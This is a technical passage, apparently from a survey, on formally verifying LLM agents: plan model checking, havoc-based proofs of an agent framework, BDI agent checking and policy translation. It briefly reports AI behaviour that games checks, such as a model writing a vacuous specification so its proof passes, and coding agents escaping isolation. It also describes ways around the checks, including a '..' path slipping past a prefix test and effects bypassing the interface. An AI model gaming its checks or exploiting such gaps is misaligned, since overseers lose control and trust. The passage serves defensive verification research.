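This is good evidence that the translation works on short plans, but weak evidence that such rules need a model checker. The safe plan has no branches or loops, so it has only one run, and a short script could check its calls in order. A runtime monitor that remembers earlier calls, like Soteria's, could also block the violations of S1, S2, S5 and S6 that the researchers tested. It could not enforce S3 and S4, which the agent breaks by omitting a call. For the other rules, checking the plan still has an advantage, because it finds the fault before the agent has done any work. Dantas and colleagues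 found no study that model-checked agents' plans on the scale of long coding tasks, which may take hundreds of actions, compared with eight calls here.

### Approval requested but not granted

S2 is described as requiring human approval, but its formula requires only that the history flag request_ir_approval_called be true. The flag becomes true when the plan calls the tool that asks the incident response team for approval. The formula does not check whether the team approved.

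The safe plan also ignores the team's answer. It stores the results of confirming the host and creating the ticket, because later calls need them, but it doesn't store the result of request_ir_approval. Its next call isolates the host, even if the team says no. nuXmv's result is correct, because every isolation in this plan comes after a request, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the description that a human had agreed.

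The flag also doesn't record what the request was about. The agent could plan to request approval to isolate one workstation, then isolate a different one, block an IP address and disable an account, and S2 would still be true. At the start of their paper, Nikolaou and colleagues give a stronger version of the rule, in which isolating a host requires approval for that host and that action. The formula they tested leaves out the host, the action and whether the request was approved.

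S2 would be sufficient if request_ir_approval returned only after a person had approved the specific action, and stopped the plan otherwise. This guarantee would be a postcondition of the tool, but CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave preconditions and postconditions to future work. A user would therefore have to make it a trusted assumption.

If the tool can return a refusal, the plan needs a test, but CaMeLoT couldn't check that test. Suppose one plan isolates the host if the answer is yes, and another isolates it if the answer is no. Because the translation omits conditions, both plans produce the same transition system, so no CTL formula can be true of one and false of the other. The verifier by He and colleagues can distinguish such plans because it tracks branch conditions.

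A formula can also require more than its description. S1 is supposed to ensure that the agent confirms a host before isolating it. But "until" in CTL requires the second event to happen, so S1 also rejects a plan that closes an obvious false alarm without confirming or isolating anything. S3 also rejects that plan, because it requires isolation on every path. S3 suits an incident in which someone has already decided to isolate the host, but not the agent's general job of sorting real alerts from false ones.

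### Safe plans that the check rejects

Letting loops repeat or stop freely keeps the model finite however many items the real loop processes, but it also adds runs that the real plan doesn't have. Suppose a plan goes through a list that contains only workstation-17, confirms each host on the list, and then isolates workstation-17. The loop runs exactly once in Python, but the model also allows a run that skips it. nuXmv therefore finds a path on which the agent isolates the host without confirming it, and rejects the plan under S1.

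Leaving out branch conditions has a similar effect. A plan may have the agent request approval if an alert is serious, and later isolate the host if the same alert is serious. The model allows a run in which the agent isolates the host without requesting approval, although the agent would actually do both or neither.

The problem is worse for "eventually" properties. Suppose a plan opens a ticket, scans every attachment in a loop, and then resolves the ticket. The real loop ends because the list of attachments is finite, but the model has a run that repeats the loop forever and never resolves the ticket, so S4 fails. A property of this kind fails whenever the model allows a loop between the trigger and the required action, or when the required action is inside a loop that the model can skip. Endless repetition doesn't cause this problem for safety properties, because a safety violation always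 occurs after finitely many steps.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, illustrates the effect with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If a model merges green and yellow into one state called "go", the model can stay in "go" forever, so the claim that the light always turns red again is false in the model but true of the light. Their method tests each counterexample against the original system. If the original has no such run, the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits a state of the model to remove it and checks again.

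Nikolaou and colleagues compare their repair loop to this method, but CaMeLoT changes the plan instead of the model. After a false alarm, the planner therefore has to repair a plan that had no fault. They argue that this often adds only one round of planning, which is a small loss compared with running a bad plan halfway. That is plausible if the planner can write the same steps without a loop. But a task with an unknown number of attachments needs the loop, so the repaired plan may fail for the same reason.

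Another remedy is a fairness constraint, which limits the checker to runs on which a given condition is true infinitely often, as in NuSMV's *FAIRNESS declarations*. Magnago demonstrates this with a counter that an outside signal can reset. The claim that the counter eventually reaches 1 is false, because the signal may reset it at every step. The claim becomes true when nuXmv considers only runs on which the counter keeps reaching 3.

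For a plan, the fairness constraint could be that the run reaches "done" and stays there. The ticket in the example would then pass. But this constraint would assume AF(done), the claim that the plan ends, so someone would have to justify that claim separately, for instance by showing that the loop goes through a finite list. Nikolaou and colleagues list AF(done) among their policy patterns and describe no fairness constraint. Without one, any plan with a loop that a run can enter would fail that policy. Even with a fairness constraint, the model can still skip a loop.

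Tracking the origin of data causes false alarms of its own. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, which also labels data by origin. In 140 test scenarios, untrusted data was present but did not influence the sensitive action. FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of them, and NeuroTaint in one. NeuroTaint's inventors ran the comparison, and it did not include CaMeLoT. But CaMeLoT carries the same risk, because it gives every result the least trustworthy origin among its inputs.

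FIDES also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which untrusted data controlled a branch. For example, an attacker's text might determine whether a payment happens, while the user supplies the amount and recipient. Because both arguments are trusted, a CaMeLoT policy that examines only the arguments would allow the payment.

### Requirements taken from the user's request

The third experiment tested whether CaMeLoT could also check that a plan does what the user asked. A language model reads the request and selects requirements from a fixed list of forms, such as "a must come before b". Ordinary software then translates these requirements into CTL.

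Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. The researchers also wrote 20 test cases, each with one correct and one faulty plan, and extracted the formulas automatically. CaMeLoT accepted all 20 correct plans and rejected all 20 faulty ones. As in the first part of the second experiment, people wrote the plans by hand.

Some of the forms say that an action must remain possible, and here the abstraction can hide a fault instead of inventing one. One user asks the agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if any look suspicious. CaMeLoT extracts this formula:

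AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ EF(call_update_password))

It means that after the agent has fetched the transactions, some path must still lead to a password change. A plan that changes the password only if nothing looks suspicious has the same transition system as the correct plan, so it passes.

Grumberg (2022) explains why in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*. A model with extra runs, like the simplified Java programs described earlier, can guarantee only properties that must hold on every run. If a property needs to hold on just some run, the run that satisfies it may be one of the extra ones. So for EF, only a failure is conclusive. If even the larger model has no path to the password change, the real plan has none either. Such a failure is harder to repair because, as Magnago notes, no single run can show that a path doesn't exist. Grumberg also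 describes models for which a check can return a third answer, "unknown", when the model lacks the detail to decide.

### Facts known only during operation

Before the run, CaMeLoT cannot determine who has access to a shared file, who is invited to a meeting or who wrote the meeting's description. It treats the description as tainted because a stranger, rather than the user, may have written something dangerous. CaMeLoT leaves most confidentiality checks to CaMeL, which looks up the permitted readers when the agent makes a tool call. CaMeL may therefore still block a plan that CaMeLoT has accepted.

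It is also unknown whether each tool will work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's restricted Python still lets errors redirect a program, which makes the program hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a special-purpose language with bounded loops and simple conditions. None of CaMeLoT's four kinds of program region represents a failed call. In the safe plan, the agent creates a ticket, requests approval, isolates the host and then resolves the ticket. nuXmv confirms that every ticket is eventually resolved or escalated. But the proof assumes that every call returns, so it doesn't cover the case where the isolation tool fails and the error stops the plan, leaving the ticket open.

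## Proofs that allow for every output or belief

CaMeLoT can search a plan because the privileged model writes all of it before the agent acts. Many agents have no such plan, and a language model instead picks each action after reading the result of the previous one. Searching every run of such an agent would require a transition system for the language model itself, and nobody knows how to write a usable one for a network with billions of parameters.

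The alternative is to assume nothing about the model. The proof lets it return any value of the right type, and has to succeed for all of them. Program verifiers have a command for this called havoc, which gives a variable an arbitrary value. Its weakest precondition is

wp(havoc x, Q) = "Q is true for every value of x"

Suppose a language model chooses the amount a of a transfer from an account with balance b. If the code subtracts a without checking it, no starting balance guarantees a nonnegative result, because b − a ≥ 0 would have to be true for every a. If the code subtracts only when 0 < a ≤ b, then every a that passes the test leaves at least 0, and any other a leaves the balance unchanged. The weakest precondition for b ≥ 0 is then b ≥ 0 itself, which doesn't depend on the amount the model chooses. The proof for the guarded file deletion likewise covered every path the agent could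 propose.

The method can only prove what the surrounding software enforces by itself. It cannot prove that a customer eventually gets a refund, because the proof would also have to hold for a model that never proposes refunds. The method also ignores how likely each output is. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary free to choose any output, but mentions combining probabilistic model checkers with assumptions about how the model selects its words as an alternative. That would give guarantees about the expected case instead of the worst case.

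The same idea works for agents that write programs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) represents the language model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs. The proof replaces each call to the model with an ordinary function of the programming language, so whatever the language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call the model.

### A framework that filters every action

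In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied havoc to PocketFlow, an agent framework that its creator describes as 100 lines long. An agent framework is the ordinary software between a language model and the outside world. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph of nodes, and the action one node emits determines which node runs next.

The framework accepts four kinds of action, which together form a type called Action. In Dafny, the verifier that Soteria also uses, the language model becomes a method that returns an Action and has no body. Dafny therefore has to consider every value of the type. The policy has three rules:

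- the agent reads only files under a configured folder, the workspace root;
- it calls only tools on a list of allowed tools;
- it takes no more than a set number of steps.

Moon and Varshney state the policy in terms of boundary events, which are the framework's effects on the outside world, such as reading a file. When the framework refuses an action, the event is "no effect".

### The theorem and its proof

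The proof uses two transition systems. The specification records only what the policy needs, while the more detailed implementation follows the framework's main loop. A refinement proof shows that every step of the implementation matches a step of the specification. The Remote Agent study had no such proof, so an error in the Lisp code could be missing from the PROMELA model.

Let Spec(m, a, f, m′) mean that action a can take the specification from state m to state m′ with event f. Impl(s, a, e, s′) means the same for the implementation. SafeSpec and SafeImpl are the policy for steps of each system. A relation R pairs states that correspond, and a relation Q pairs events that correspond. The implementation refines the specification if three conditions are true:

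1. The starting states correspond: R(m₀, s₀).
2. If R(m, s) and Impl(s, a, e, s′), then there are f and m′ such that Spec(m, a, f, m′), Q(f, e) and R(m′, s′).
3. For all such matching steps, SafeSpec(m, a, f, m′) implies SafeImpl(s, a, e, s′).

Both systems must also have at least one possible step for every action in every state.

The soundness theorem has two premises. The specification obeys the policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines the specification. The conclusion is that the implementation also obeys the policy at every step, whatever actions it receives. In symbols, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every run of the implementation on that sequence,

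SafeImpl(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every i ≥ 0

We can prove this by building, for any run of the implementation, a matching run of the specification one step at a time. The starting states correspond by condition 1. If the construction has reached corresponding states mᵢ and sᵢ, and the implementation's next step is Impl(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), then condition 2 gives a step of the specification with the same action aᵢ, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state, so the construction can continue. By induction, it covers the whole run.

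This gives a run of the specification on exactly the actions that the language model chose. The specification satisfies the policy on every sequence of actions, including this one, so SafeSpec is true at every step. By condition 3, SafeImpl is also true at every step.

The argument holds wherever the actions come from, whether a well-behaved model, a model that an attacker controls, or a random number generator. The main task is to prove condition 2 for a real framework, which requires an invariant, as loops do in Hoare logic. PocketFlow's invariant includes the clause that the length of the recorded history matches the step count.

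### One permitted read and one refused

This example covers only the rule about files, with /home/ana/project/ as the workspace root. The specification's state is the list of files read so far. The implementation's state also includes a log of all requests. Two states correspond if their lists of files are equal, and two events correspond if they are the same. The language model outputs a request to read a file of notes, then a request to read Ana's private key, which is outside the project.

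| Action | Event | Files read (both systems) | Requests in the log (implementation only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | none | 0 |
| read /home/ana/project/notes.md | file read | notes.md | 1 |
| read /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa | no effect | notes.md | 2 |

For the notes, both systems read the file and add it to their lists, so the lists stay equal. For the key, the implementation finds that the path is outside the project, logs the request and does nothing else. The specification matches this with a "no effect" step. Both events satisfy the policy.

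If a programmer opened the file before testing the path, the second event would be a read of id_rsa. The specification has no step with that event, so condition 2 would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

### What Dafny proved about PocketFlow

The proof consists of six Dafny modules. Its final lemma shows that, in every run, every recorded file path starts with the workspace root, every recorded tool call is on the list of allowed tools, and the step count never exceeds its limit.

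Language models wrote most of this in a seven-phase pipeline that Moon and Varshney built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the model of the framework and the proof. When a check failed, the pipeline could change only the proof file. The researchers ran it four times, on an agent that reads files and on one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny proved everything required, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. These figures don't include the human work of building the pipeline and its templates.

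Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. The guarantee applies to this new program and not to the original PocketFlow. Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled program with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The proof does not model concurrency, so, as in the file deletion, it does not cover what can happen between the check and the action.

The rule about files may have a simpler gap. The lemma expresses it with a function called StartsWith. If this function compares the text of the path with the text of the root, as its name suggests, then the path

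/home/ana/project/../.ssh/id_rsa

passes, because it begins with the right characters. But ".." means the parent folder, so the path leads to Ana's private key. Unless some other part of the software resolves such paths first, the framework would open the key and the lemma would still be true.

### Checks against empty specifications

A language model that writes both a specification and its proof can succeed by writing a specification that requires nothing. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. One is an information barrier: the phase that writes the safety property sees the framework's interface and a template, but not its code. It therefore can't just describe what the code already does. The other is a set of three tests that every specification must pass before the final proof:

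- Dafny can parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails if the pipeline strips the invariant to a bare minimum and empties the lemmas. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- The proof fails after a language model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

All the specifications passed, including one that left the agent's documents unprotected. The question-answering agent has a list of documents it may open, and it records each one it opens. The template had fields for tool calls and allowed tools but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the pipeline recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the rule about tools also protected the documents.

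To measure the barrier's effect, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without it. The language model could then see that documents are not tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls empty. With no tool calls listed, the rule that every tool call is on the allowed list was true, and it would have stayed true even if the agent had opened a forbidden document. An empty log also made a rule true in the airline example, but in that case the agent had in fact cancelled nothing.

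Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list mentioned in a safety rule can have entries in some run. This would catch the empty list of tool calls but not a faulty path comparison, because the list of files does have entries.

### If an effect bypasses the interface

The theorem concerns events in a model. It supports conclusions about files and networks only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity.

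If this is true, no output of the language model can make the framework read a file whose path fails the test. Moon and Varshney write that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it".

If the assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but Ana's key may leak. Before the framework can check an action, a parser must turn the model's text into a value of type Action. Suppose the parser did this by running the text as Python code. The text could then open the key and send it to a stranger during parsing, before there was any action to refuse, and the recorded events would all still obey the policy. Moon and Varshney list other routes, including direct Python calls, network access the process already has, and bugs in the operating system.

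An allowed tool can have a similar effect. The PocketFlow rule checks only which tool the agent calls. If the allowed tools include a command line, every call to it is permitted, whatever the command does. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee then covers only what the command line itself prevents. How strong the guarantee is therefore depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designer offers.

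They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox that blocks the other routes, but the sandbox has no comparable proof. As an example of the risk, they cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for almost ten years.

Moon and Varshney argue that their assumption, unlike assumptions about a model's training, doesn't get weaker as models become more capable. This is only partly convincing. Whether there is a way around the interface depends on the code, not the model, but a more capable model is more likely to find one if it exists. Some of the coding agents discussed later got out of their isolation. An engineer who is 95% sure that there is no way around the interface should worry more about the other 5% when the model is better at finding bugs.

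Moon and Varshney make clear that the guarantee doesn't cover truthfulness or deception, even if the interface is perfect. The agent can read notes.md with permission and then tell Ana that her project has no deadline when the notes give one. A rule can restrict who receives a message, but checking whether the message is misleading requires interpreting its text, and the proof excludes interpretation by design.

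### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Havoc treats the decision-maker as a black box. If the decision-maker is a readable program, one can instead run it on every possible input. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) did this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* for BDI agents, whose programs have explicit beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals the agent is actively pursuing).

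One of their agents is a cruise control for a car. Its program consists of short rules in a language called Gwendolen. In plain English, two of them are:

- The car can accelerate if the agent believes that the distance to the car in front is safe, and does not believe that the driver is accelerating or braking.
- If the agent's goal is to reach the speed limit and it believes that the car can accelerate, it accelerates.

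In their satellite and car systems, a separate layer turns raw measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken", before they reach the decision program. The researchers can therefore read that layer's code and list every belief the program could receive. The single-lane cruise control has four: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each may be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations.

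Their checker, Agent JPF, is built on Java PathFinder, which came out of the Remote Agent work. It runs the agent's actual program in a small test environment that supplies a random set of incoming beliefs after each action. Each time, the checker saves the program's state, continues with one set, then returns to that state and tries the next, until it has tried every set in every state it can reach. This includes contradictory sets, such as the driver braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor might report.

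To keep the search small, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the agent's reasoning takes no time, so incoming beliefs change only when the agent acts. The search could therefore miss an error like the Remote Agent's, where a signal arrived between a comparison and the step that relied on it.

### A satellite with a broken thruster

The largest case study concerned satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. A ground station can communicate with such a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so the satellite must handle many faults alone. It has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines. If one line breaks, the agent can switch to the other.

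The developers hadn't written this program to be verified. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig. The table shows what Dennis and colleagues then proved about a single satellite that has to take the middle position in a line. All three results assume that the satellite eventually receives any plan it requests and eventually believes it is in position after carrying out a plan.

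| Thrusters that may fail | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | it is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
| x | it is holding the middle position, if switching fuel lines always repairs x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | it is holding the middle position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

With all three thrusters at risk, there were eight possible incoming beliefs, and so up to 256 combinations of them after each action. Dennis and colleagues could not prove the second row's stronger result for three thrusters because the automaton for the property became too large to build in a reasonable time. They ran the checks on an ordinary laptop and called the checker's slowness their most urgent problem.

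The search also found mistakes that the tests had missed. The program lacked rules for some situations in which information changes quickly. In one, the satellite has already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learns that another thruster has broken. In another, a thruster breaks again after the agent has repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added rules for these cases.

"Every combination" means every combination of the listed beliefs. The runs in the table used only the middle position, although the program includes seven others. For groups of satellites, the researchers listed only the messages that the other satellites' programs can send, so the results don't cover corrupted messages or a malicious sender.

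### Believing that an action is safe

"The agent never does harm" is a claim about the world. Agent JPF can't check it, because nothing in the search represents the actual road or the actual orbit. It checks whether the agent ever chooses an action without believing that the action is safe. For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved

G(accelerate ⇒ B safe)

where B means "the agent believes that". Suppose a sensor reports a gap of 80 metres in fog when the real gap is 20. The agent believes that the distance is safe, accelerates and hits the car in front. The formula is true throughout.

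To get from the belief to the road, one needs a further premise:

G(B safe ⇒ safe)

which states that whenever the agent believes the distance is safe, it is. Together the two formulas imply G(accelerate ⇒ safe). The premise is a trusted assumption about the sensors and the calculation behind the belief. Dennis and colleagues regard it as an advantage that such assumptions appear as separate formulas, where a reader can see them, rather than deep inside a model of the environment.

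In another of their examples, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the survivor, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. To prove that the robot actually finds the survivor, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays in one place. If the survivor can crawl from an unsearched square to a searched one, the proof fails.

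The cruise control also illustrates how an error can hide in the premise. Dennis and colleagues took their test for a safe distance from Loos and colleagues, who had proved that cars using it do not collide. In the version that Dennis and colleagues print, the distance is safe if

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x and v are position and speed, with f for the car behind and l for the car in front. A is the greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking, B the strongest braking and ε the reaction time. During the reaction time, the car behind covers v_fε + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v_f + Aε. Adding its braking distance from that speed gives

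v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

The printed formula lacks the term εv_f. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², with A = 2 m/s² and a reaction time of one second. Any gap above 1.4 metres counts as safe under the printed formula, but the cars need 43.4 metres. The omission may well be a misprint that never reached the code. Either way, it doesn't affect the proof about the agent's choices, because Dennis and colleagues assume that "safe" has been calculated correctly.

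How a rule refers to belief also matters. If the distance sensor fails completely, the agent may have no belief about the distance. It then satisfies the rule "never accelerate while believing that it is unsafe" even if it accelerates. The rule that Dennis and colleagues proved requires the agent to believe that the distance is safe before accelerating, so an agent with no belief must not accelerate.

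### Why the decision program has to be readable

Agent JPF evaluates "the agent believes that the distance is safe" by checking the agent's store of beliefs. It evaluates "the agent intends to free the survivor" by checking for that goal and a plan chosen to achieve it. A language model has no such store. It may write "the distance is safe" before it acts, but Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. A proof about that sentence would therefore not establish how the model decided to act.

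A readable program also lets a checker prove stronger claims. Dennis and colleagues could prove that the satellite eventually believes it is in position, because the checker could determine which action the program would choose in each state. With havoc, the checker must also allow for a model that never fires a thruster, so it can't prove the same claim.

Deduction can also replace the search. Earlier researchers developed a framework for agents written in a language called GOAL, using Hoare triples whose preconditions and postconditions describe the agent's beliefs and goals. Proving a triple shows that it holds for every possible state of mind, without checking the states one by one. Jensen (2022), in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, rewrote this framework in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL so that a computer checks every proof. The framework takes about 2,400 lines,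 and the proof for one simple agent takes another 1,100. Jensen assumes that only the agent itself changes its beliefs, so his proofs don't cover the unexpected sensor reports that revealed the missing rules in the satellite's program.

For robots in dangerous places, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends using a BDI agent for the main decisions and Agent JPF to check it. The tool checks the program code that the robot will run, and does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

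Other researchers have brought language models into BDI agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs are sentences in ordinary English and a neural network decides whether they imply the condition for using a plan. People can read such beliefs easily, but a checker can no longer look up whether "the gap looks comfortable" implies "it is safe to accelerate". The checker could treat the network's answer as havoc and explore both yes and no. A proof would then show what the agent does after each answer, but not that the answer is correct, which would be one more trusted assumption.

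## Turning written rules into formal ones

The proofs described so far all start from a formula, but companies write their rules in English. Somebody has to translate them, and the result of a check applies only to the formula, which may not match what the English rule meant. He et al. had to correct some of Soteria's formulas by hand. A translator can misread a clear rule, or pick one meaning of an unclear rule without noticing the others. Language models misread clear text much less often now than in 2024, but if the text leaves a rule's meaning open, no translator can settle it from the text alone.

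### One refund rule, three formulas

Suppose a shop has the rule "refunds above 100 dollars need a manager's approval". The rule doesn't specify whether the approval must come before the refund, whether several small refunds are added together, or whether a manager may approve a refund she requested herself. The table gives three plausible formulas for the refunds on one order.

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
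|---|---|---|
| Before | G(refund ∧ a > 100 ⇒ approved) | A manager approves each refund above $100 before the agent pays it. |
| Anytime | G(refund ∧ a > 100 ⇒ F approved) | A manager approves each refund above $100, before or after the payment. |
| Total | G(refund ∧ total > 100 ⇒ approved_by_other) | Once the refunds on the order exceed $100 in total, the agent may pay only if a manager who did not request the refund has approved. |

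Here `a` is the current refund, and `total` is the sum of all refunds on the order, including the current one. The flag `approved` becomes true when any manager approves a refund on the order, and stays true. The flag `approved_by_other` works the same way, except that approvals from whoever requested the refund don't count.

| Run | Before | Anytime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $150, and a manager approves it that evening. | violated | satisfied | violated |
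| The agent pays $60 and then another $60. Nobody approves. | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| A manager requests $150 for her own purchase and approves it. The agent pays. | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| A customer requests $120, and a manager approves. The agent pays $500. | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

A model checker would correctly find that a plan paying $60 twice violates Total but not Before. The checker cannot determine which rule the shop meant.

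Every run that satisfies Total also satisfies Before, and every run that satisfies Before also satisfies Anytime. Total is therefore the strictest rule, but it blocks a refund if the only manager on duty requested it for a customer. It also requires a manager's approval for the fifth item when a customer returns five $25 items from a large order. A runtime monitor can't enforce Anytime by blocking payments, because the approval may still arrive later.

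The fourth run satisfies all three formulas because none of them includes the amount the manager approved. Three people translating the rule separately could all leave out that amount.

### The benchmark behind the 24.8% figure

Dantas and colleagues conclude in their survey that specification is the bottleneck for verifying agents. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct. PDDL is the standard input language for planning software. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, starting state and goal. A planner then searches for actions that lead to the goal.

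Both figures come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) built from 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and problem files. In the tasks, robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The language model receives the description and a finished domain file, and writes only the problem file. The figures therefore measure how well models translate starting states and goals. A rule about when an action is allowed would be a precondition in the domain file, which the models did not write.

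Two correct problem files can look quite different. With three blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2 and b2 is on b3" already implies that b3 is on the table, that nothing is on b1 and that the robot's hand is empty. A file may list those facts or leave them out. The equivalence test allows for this in three steps:

1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and labelled edges from each fact to its objects.
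2. Add to each goal every fact that must be true in all reachable states that meet the goal.
3. Search for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs that preserves all labels and edges.

Zuo and colleagues prove that such a matching exists exactly when the two files describe the same planning problem.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. In about 70% of cases, a planner would therefore have returned a plan for the wrong problem. The 34.2% score came from the largest Gemma 2 model after further training on the benchmark. A large share of the errors were fairly superficial. Models often added object types, which are common in public versions of these tasks but absent from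 the benchmark's versions of the first two tasks. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored types.

Later models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equivalence test to about 60 Planetarium problems per model. The models could revise each file up to twice, using feedback from a parser, a planner and a language model acting as critic.

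| Model | Correct on first attempt, no example (%) | Correct after revision, with one example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 |

The first column is closest to the 2024 test. A model with a perfect score on 60 problems could still have an error rate of up to about 5%, but the survey's figure is clearly out of date for strong models on these three kinds of task.

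A refund rule also needs amounts, which Planetarium's tasks don't have. Rosa and colleagues tested PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations. The automatic checks and the critic accepted at least 93% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. This comparison is stricter than the equivalence test and can reject a different but equally good encoding, so it doesn't show how many files were wrong. The critic was too unreliable to settle the question, since it agreed with the researchers in only 13 of the 24 cases they judged by hand. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

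Some rules have no correct translation. If the shop's records don't show who requested a refund, no formula over those records can express Total. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals in everyday English, 45 of which were impossible to express in the domain provided. More than half of the 90 came from colleagues who had never used PDDL. The models answered 92% to 96% correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. This happened more often with an earlier prompt that did not give reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

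### Correct verdicts from incorrect models

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate whole plans into input for the model checker NuSMV. They took plan verification tasks from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems in English, and reduced each task to deciding whether a plan is valid. Given one worked example, the language model wrote a transition system and an LTL formula. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, and each action could change these variables only if its precondition was true. Another variable, "stage", kept the actions in order. The formula was F(goal), meaning that the plan eventually reaches the goal.

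If an action's precondition is false when the plan reaches it, the action has no effect, and the run usually misses the goal. But F(goal) could still be true for a plan with an impossible step if the goal didn't depend on that step.

| Model | Method | No verdict (%) | Accuracy of the verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | asked directly | 0 | 80.4 |
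| GPT-5 | asked directly | 0 | 99.6 |

The accuracy figures leave out the cases with no verdict, in which errors in the translation stopped the check. If we count these as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right in about 89% of cases. Almost all its wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans. Of the plans it accepted, 99.4% were valid, but it rejected 6.7% of the valid plans that received a verdict. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.3%. Asking GPT-5 directly whether the plan was valid gave better results and took a third of the time.

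Ramani and colleagues describe two kinds of translation error, though they don't fully classify the errors. Some translations had invalid syntax, so NuSMV couldn't check them. Others passed the check although they did not fully reflect the plan. An error in meaning doesn't always lower the score, because omitting a precondition that happens to be true doesn't change the verdict. The 96.3% therefore measures how often the verdicts were right, and the researchers did not measure how many transition systems were faithful to the plans. One advantage of the formal version is that a person can read it and notice a missing precondition.

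### Repeated translation and human review at Amazon

Amazon Web Services' Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) service compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the service, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives fuller results.

A language model first translates the policy into a policy model, M, which consists of variables and logical rules. People can then review and correct M. For each exchange with the chatbot, language models write down a premise P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, the claim in the answer. An automatic solver then works out the verdict:

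- impossible, if M contradicts P;
- invalid, if M and P together imply that C is false;
- valid, if M and P together imply C;
- satisfiable, if they imply neither, so that the answer depends on further facts.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The ordinary price is $35.75, but visitors can buy credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each. With 15 credits the visit costs $35.34, even though using credits reduces the senior discount. The solver found this combination. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly judged the chatbot's answer correct when asked directly.

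To catch mistranslations, ARc has three language models translate each exchange separately. The solver compares the meanings of the translations, so translations with different wording can still agree. By default, all three must agree; otherwise, ARc reports that the translation is ambiguous.

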